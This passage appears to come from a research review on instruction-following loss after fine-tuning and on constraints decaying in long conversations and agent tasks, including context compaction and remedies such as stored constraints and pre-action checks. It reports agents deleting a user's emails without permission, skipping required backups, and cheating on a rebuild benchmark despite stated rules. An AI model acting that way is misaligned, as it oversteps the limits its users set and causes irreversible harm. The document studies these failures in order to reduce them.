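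Some of the lost compliance may come from shorter answers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports large drops on IFEval after ordinary supervised tuning. In one case, Qwen3 4B's average response to the benchmark shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. A response of that length can't meet a minimum of 400 words or include many required sections, even if the model still understands the instructions. Setting a minimum length that the shorter responses could meet would help show how much of the loss is due to length.

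Other losses are smaller. *CapTrack* (2026) compared general fine-tuning with fine-tuning on legal text and measured how well models followed a required output format. Supervised tuning lowered format compliance by 9.2% for Llama models but only slightly for Qwen and Gemma. Qwen models were otherwise fairly stable, but instruction following was among the abilities that declined.

The training method makes a large difference. *Retaining by Doing* trained the same models on each of three tasks, once with supervised examples and once with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 41.6% to 0% after supervised training on Countdown, a number puzzle, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzle. AlpacaEval measures the quality of chat responses, not compliance with constraints, but a model that wins no comparisons has probably stopped answering requests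 properly.

This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, making some more likely than others, while supervised training can push the model towards text it would seldom have written.

Developers who need supervised training have other ways to limit the damage:

- Adjust the size of each update according to the model's current error, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes.
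- Mix ordinary assistant replies into the new training data, the approach of *InstructReplay* (2026).
- Use the tuned model together with its parent, as in SFT-as-context, which kept the new skill and reduced the loss of general ones.
- Merge the tuned model's weights with the original's, or train only a small set of added weights (LoRA). *CapTrack* found that both involve a trade-off between general ability and performance on legal tasks.

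An average over several benchmarks can hide a loss of compliance. *InstructReplay* defines forgetting as the mean decline on five tests, including IFEval, so a model that lost 20 points on IFEval and nothing on the other four would have a forgetting score of only 4. This is a good reason to report the largest single decline as well.

### Planning, revising and retrying

Users who can't train a model can still change how it handles a prompt. Vasileva tested three ways of doing this on CSE, each with three models.

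In the planning test, the prompt told the model to plan before writing, and a control prompt allowed the same number of tokens without this instruction. Average compliance with each constraint followed almost the same curve in both conditions, with fitted values of 63.9% with planning and 64.0% without it for prompts with eight constraints. Two of the models wrote a plan every time, so they hadn't ignored the instruction.

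For self-correction, the model checked and revised its own response. This raised the joint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude 4.7 Opus. At best, it let models handle one or two more constraints before their joint rate fell below half. The comparison is approximate because some second attempts failed to run.

Self-correction depends on the model detecting its mistakes. A model that checked its own work as poorly as GPT-4o judged ManyIFEval's ten-instruction responses would leave most failures uncorrected. Splitting the request into separate constraints could make failures easier to detect. DeCRIM, a 2024 method by Ferraz and colleagues, splits requests this way and then has a model repeatedly critique and refine the response, which takes several model calls per prompt.

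Writing the response first and applying the constraint afterwards may also help. One version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, trained with IF-RLVR, scored 45.9 on IFBench when it had to meet the constraints while writing, and 71.7 when it revised a finished response to meet one constraint. Some of this gap may arise because the revision task had fewer constraints. A model trained in a similar way from the untuned Qwen2.5 7B scored higher on writing (55.8) than on revising (50.0).

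### Why five attempts gain less than expected

Vasileva's third test gave models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If a model has probability *p* of passing and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes is:

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If attempts were independent, a model that passes a third of the time would pass at least once in five attempts 87% of the time, a gain of about 53 points. The largest gains Vasileva measured were 22 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus and 24 for Llama 4 Maverick, around two fifths of that. Retries let models handle one or two more constraints, about the same benefit as self-correction.

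The attempts were almost always different texts, but a model that failed a prompt once usually failed it again. This is consistent with Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent, because that finding concerns different constraints within one response, while retries depend on whether the same prompt fails across several responses.

Vasileva concludes that models repeat the same failure in each attempt. But differences in difficulty between prompts could produce the same shortfall even if the mistakes varied. Suppose a model always passes 10 out of 100 prompts, passes 47 half the time and never passes the other 43. It would pass 33.5% of the prompts with one attempt and 55.5% with five, a gain of 22 points. On the 43 prompts it never passes, the model might break a word limit in one attempt and a letter ban in the next.

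Retries also require a way to identify the successful response, which the verifiers provided in the experiment. A user without a verifier would have to read all five responses or trust a judge, so the measured gains are the most that choosing among five attempts could achieve.

### Rewriting the list of instructions

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* tests a cheaper remedy, an "instruction compiler" that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the prompt once for repeated use. The model groups the instructions by type, merges those that overlap and sets priorities for those that conflict. The rewritten prompt is a numbered checklist with format rules near the end and a final reminder to check every item.

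For prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself followed 1.2 points fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers also tried adding text without the rewrite and reordering the instructions without changing their wording. These are the shares of instructions that each model followed with 20 in the prompt:

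| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Compiled list | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Original with added text | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Reordered list | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from extra text or a new order, so its improvement came from the rewriting itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, every change to the original list made compliance worse at this length. In a smaller test on nine models from three companies, stronger models also tended to gain less. The largest model gained least at OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet did worse with the rewrite than the larger Opus. The weakest model also gained less than the next weakest.

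The researchers suggest that strong models already work out the structure of a list, while weaker ones need it made explicit. GPT-5-mini's gain could also partly reflect a better choice of which instructions to give up, because the test prompts contain pairs of instructions that cannot both be followed, many of them involving JSON. If the compiler gives another format priority over JSON, a model can follow several instructions that were impossible before. This would not help with a list whose instructions are all compatible, so running the compiler on compatible lists would separate the two explanations.

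## Constraints in long conversations and agent tasks

Most of the tests so far involve a single response. In a long conversation, a user may state a constraint once and expect every later response to follow it. Users may expect the same of agents, which are language models that carry out a task by calling tools, such as programs that read and edit files.

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix some failing login tests and adds, "Do not edit the configuration files." The agent then makes 200 tool calls over several hours. Several things now make the ban harder to follow than it would be in one response:

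- The ban gets further away. By the 150th call, a great deal of code and test output stands between it and the agent's next action.
- The text in between can pull the other way. An error message might name a setting in a configuration file, for example.
- Later requests can do the same. If the developer writes "The tests are timing out, please get them to pass," the quickest fix may be to raise a limit in a configuration file.
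- The conversation may outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. The agent's software then replaces earlier messages with a summary, which may leave the ban out.

The agent also gets many chances to break the ban, just as a model does in a long response. With a 1% chance at each of 50 edits, the agent breaks the ban about 40% of the time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that an agent is certain to break a constraint eventually if the minimum chances of breaking it at successive opportunities add up to infinity. A constant 1% chance meets this condition. If the chances were instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their sum would be finite, and the agent would have about a 29% chance of never breaking the constraint. The proof applies to any repeated risk, so experiments are needed to measure the risk for language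 models.

### Resuming a task after unrelated conversation

Shen and colleagues built the SCARBench benchmark to measure this risk. In its 103 scenarios, an agent with working tools handles files, email, finance, devices and calendars, network requests or scripts. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. For the next 84 messages, they discuss subjects such as Kyoto's authors, Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file.

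Each scenario has four versions. The history is either short or long, with about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation in the long one, and the final request either repeats the constraint or doesn't. Programs check whether the agent finished the task, took the precaution first and left everything in a safe state. These are the shares of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the constraint:

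| Model | Short history, repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

Shen and colleagues cite MultiChallenge, a 2025 benchmark, as earlier evidence that models can become less likely to follow instructions over a long dialogue. The table shows that 2026 models still have this problem, though the larger ones complied in most runs.

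A GHOST event is a pair of runs with long histories in which the agent works safely when the request repeats the constraint and unsafely when it doesn't. This happened in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's pairs, almost the same as the 11.4-point difference between the two unsafe rates. The pairing adds little information because the two runs are separate random samples.

The comparison rules out several explanations. The agents could do the tasks safely, since they usually did when the request repeated the constraint. They also understood that resuming the task included the precaution, since they usually took it after a short history. The constraint was still in the text the model received.

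The scores don't rule out plain forgetting, because nobody asked the agents what the constraint was. An agent that couldn't recall the backup rule would get the same score as one that recalled it and skipped the backup. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't identify a forgetting mechanism inside the model.

SCARBench also covers only one kind of constraint, a precaution required before a risky action, so every violation is a skipped step. A ban on editing configuration files has no such step and might be easier or harder to follow. SCARBench's conversations also contain unrelated chat, while a coding agent's history is full of text about the project, which could either reinforce the ban or lead the agent to break it.

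### Remembering a constraint without following it

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, test models on a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation has one lasting constraint, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. Later questions cover related topics, and some invite longer answers. They score the responses at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and also ask models what the constraint was. They use the term "state integrity collapse" for cases where a model can still state a constraint but no longer follows it.

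After each failure, the researchers asked the model to list its active constraints. They asked in a copy of the conversation up to that point, so the question couldn't act as a reminder in the original. Seven models failed 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those failures (89%), the model could state the constraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the share was still 84% without it.

This seems to rule out plain forgetting, but some of the 79 failures may have followed the constraint, because a response must also deal properly with the current question to pass. In a smaller check, Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately for 70 responses. Thirty failed overall, but 17 of those had followed the constraint. The other 13 broke it, and the model could state the constraint in only three of those cases.

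The smaller check therefore suggests forgetting, but it too has a problem, because a model may refuse to reveal instructions it remembers. The other ten violations all came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never stated the constraint, even in the nine tests where they followed it. In one case, Claude obeyed a rule about giving a word count and then refused to state the rule.

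A third test, which left out Gemini and scored only compliance with the constraint, gives better evidence. The six other models broke constraints in four of 72 trials at turn 12, three at turn 30 and seven at turn 50. In all seven failures at turn 50, the model could state the constraint, and five of them required the model to count something in its own response.

So models break constraints that they can state, but the length of the conversation may not be the reason. A model that can't count its own words will miss a word count at any turn, and this test didn't compare later turns with the first. The rise from four failures to seven could also be chance. Correct recall doesn't fully rule out forgetting, because asking a model to list the constraints prompts it to look for them in a way that an ordinary question doesn't.

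In the main test, the average score fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Longer conversations may be harder. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% at turn 50, compared with 96% at turn 12 in the main test. These scores again combine compliance with answer quality.

### Bans and requirements over many turns

Models may follow some types of constraint for longer than others. Zhu and Yuan report scores by type, but these are unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's five category scores average 89%, while its overall score is 98.4%.

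*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared bans with requirements in a scripted session about a faulty web application. At the second turn, the model read a file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five bans, such as never using bullet points. Between turns 5 and 25, it had to write a long incident report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

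Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It included the required incident number every time. Of the other three models with results for each rule, two also broke bans more often than requirements, and Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout.

Gamage attributes the difference to attention being spread over more text. Another possible cause is that earlier responses show the model what to include but not what to avoid. Each response with the incident number gives the model another example to copy, whereas a response without bullet points contains no sign that they are banned. Once a response breaks the ban, its bullet points become an example to copy too.

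Text length predicted failures better than the number of turns did, but the kind of text also mattered. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools made violations more common. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, neutral descriptions of at least the same length had much less effect. Gamage didn't run this comparison on the models that showed the gap between bans and requirements. Many of the 12 models also date from 2025 or earlier. Results for formatting rules may not predict how agents treat rules with serious consequences.

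### Summaries that leave constraints out

In a long conversation or agent task, a constraint can disappear from the model's input. As the conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the agent's software usually has a model summarise it and then continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect on seven models. An agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the earlier context was summarised, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never seen it. Chen then checked 81 of the summarised runs. The models never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary included it, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary left it out.

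Chen tested the cause more directly by editing the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when Chen put them back. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 runs.

Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies but only 6 for rules that models tend to follow without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The summaries were also deliberately short. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of summaries that kept the rule from 23% to 88%.

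*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an agent that managed an inbox. The user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was summarized. Afterwards, the user sent only a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

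In a larger test by the same team, summaries kept only 17% of constraints on average. Most of the summarisers were open models, and many of the 100,000-token histories were separate conversations joined together. A summariser could reasonably treat a constraint from the first conversation as expired, although it was worded to apply to the whole session.

Results are better in real coding sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 such sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. It lost only 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the exclusions, such as a ban on touching certain files. Their explanation is that an agent can rediscover a required feature by rereading the code, while an exclusion usually exists only in the conversation.

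The developer's ban on editing configuration files is an exclusion. If each summary had the same 63% chance of keeping it, the ban would have a 25% chance of surviving three summaries. The true chance could be higher, because a constraint prominent enough to survive one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

Salle and colleagues also studied repeated summaries in a benchmark where agents rebuild a program from scratch. The rules forbid copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that isn't original. The summariser had instructions to keep such constraints, but the average summary omitted 0.5 of the three rules with Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 with GPT-5.4 and 2.7 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

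The average loss rose from 0.9 rules in the first summary to 2.65 in the thirtieth. Later summaries start from earlier ones, so a lost rule seldom returns. The mix of models may also contribute to the rise. The GPT models lost the most rules, and they probably wrote a larger share of the late summaries because they summarised most often.

In this benchmark, agents began cheating before the first summary, while the rules were still in their context, so losing a rule isn't the only reason agents exceed their limits.

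### Restating and storing constraints

The simplest remedy is to repeat the constraint. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after the summary, the share of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30% to 13%. Misleading summaries may explain some of the remaining deletions, which happened even though the constraint was present. At least one summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

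Software can also store constraints separately and add them back after every summary. Chen did this by copying the rules into the new context, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero. Wang and colleagues had a model extract the constraints and attach them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints, and models chose the compliant action in 93% to 96% of tests.

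Storing constraints can help even when the original text is still in the model's context. In Shen and colleagues' method, STAR-Guard, a model reads each user message and records any lasting constraint, along with the actions it applies to. When a later task matches a stored constraint, the software adds that constraint to the request. A program then checks each tool call before it takes effect and, if needed, performs a missing precaution or blocks the action.

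They compared this with other remedies on Qwen3.5 4B, using long histories and requests that didn't repeat the constraint:

| Remedy | Finished safely | Finished but broke the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder to follow earlier requirements | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Three earlier messages found by keyword search | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Summary of the conversation | 56.9% | 35.3% |
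| Stored constraint added to the request | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Check before each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Stored constraint and check | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The general reminder made little difference, so the agent seems to need the specific constraint. With the full method, GPT-5.5's unsafe rate fell from 12.4% to zero and the share of tasks it finished safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the method improved safety without blocking everything. But its checks suit SCARBench's scenarios unusually well, since each has one clear precaution that a program can recognise. A rule such as "don't make risky changes" would be much harder to check.

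Zhu and Yuan tested a similar method on ordinary conversations, restating the constraint at every turn, checking each response and allowing up to two retries. The method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0% to 96.0%. Restating the constraint accounted for about 62% of the improvement on average and used about 13% more tokens.

A stored constraint can also become outdated. After a user had changed or cancelled a constraint, models that had only the conversation followed the old version in one of 35 tests. They followed it in 26 when the software kept restating it, and in none when the stored record was updated. If the developer later allows the agent to edit one configuration file, the record has to change too.

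In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) kept decisions and limits for very long tasks in files that the agent reread whenever its context was reset. Their agent reproduced a published research result over ten days and 47 resets. The study had no comparison run without the files, so it can't show how much they helped.

In that run, some of the models assigned to watch a job stopped before it had finished. The team's system added a rule against this to every set of instructions, but models stopped early again. The problem ended only when the software prevented a model from stopping while its job was running. The developer could likewise make the configuration files read-only, so that the ban would hold even if the agent lost track of it.
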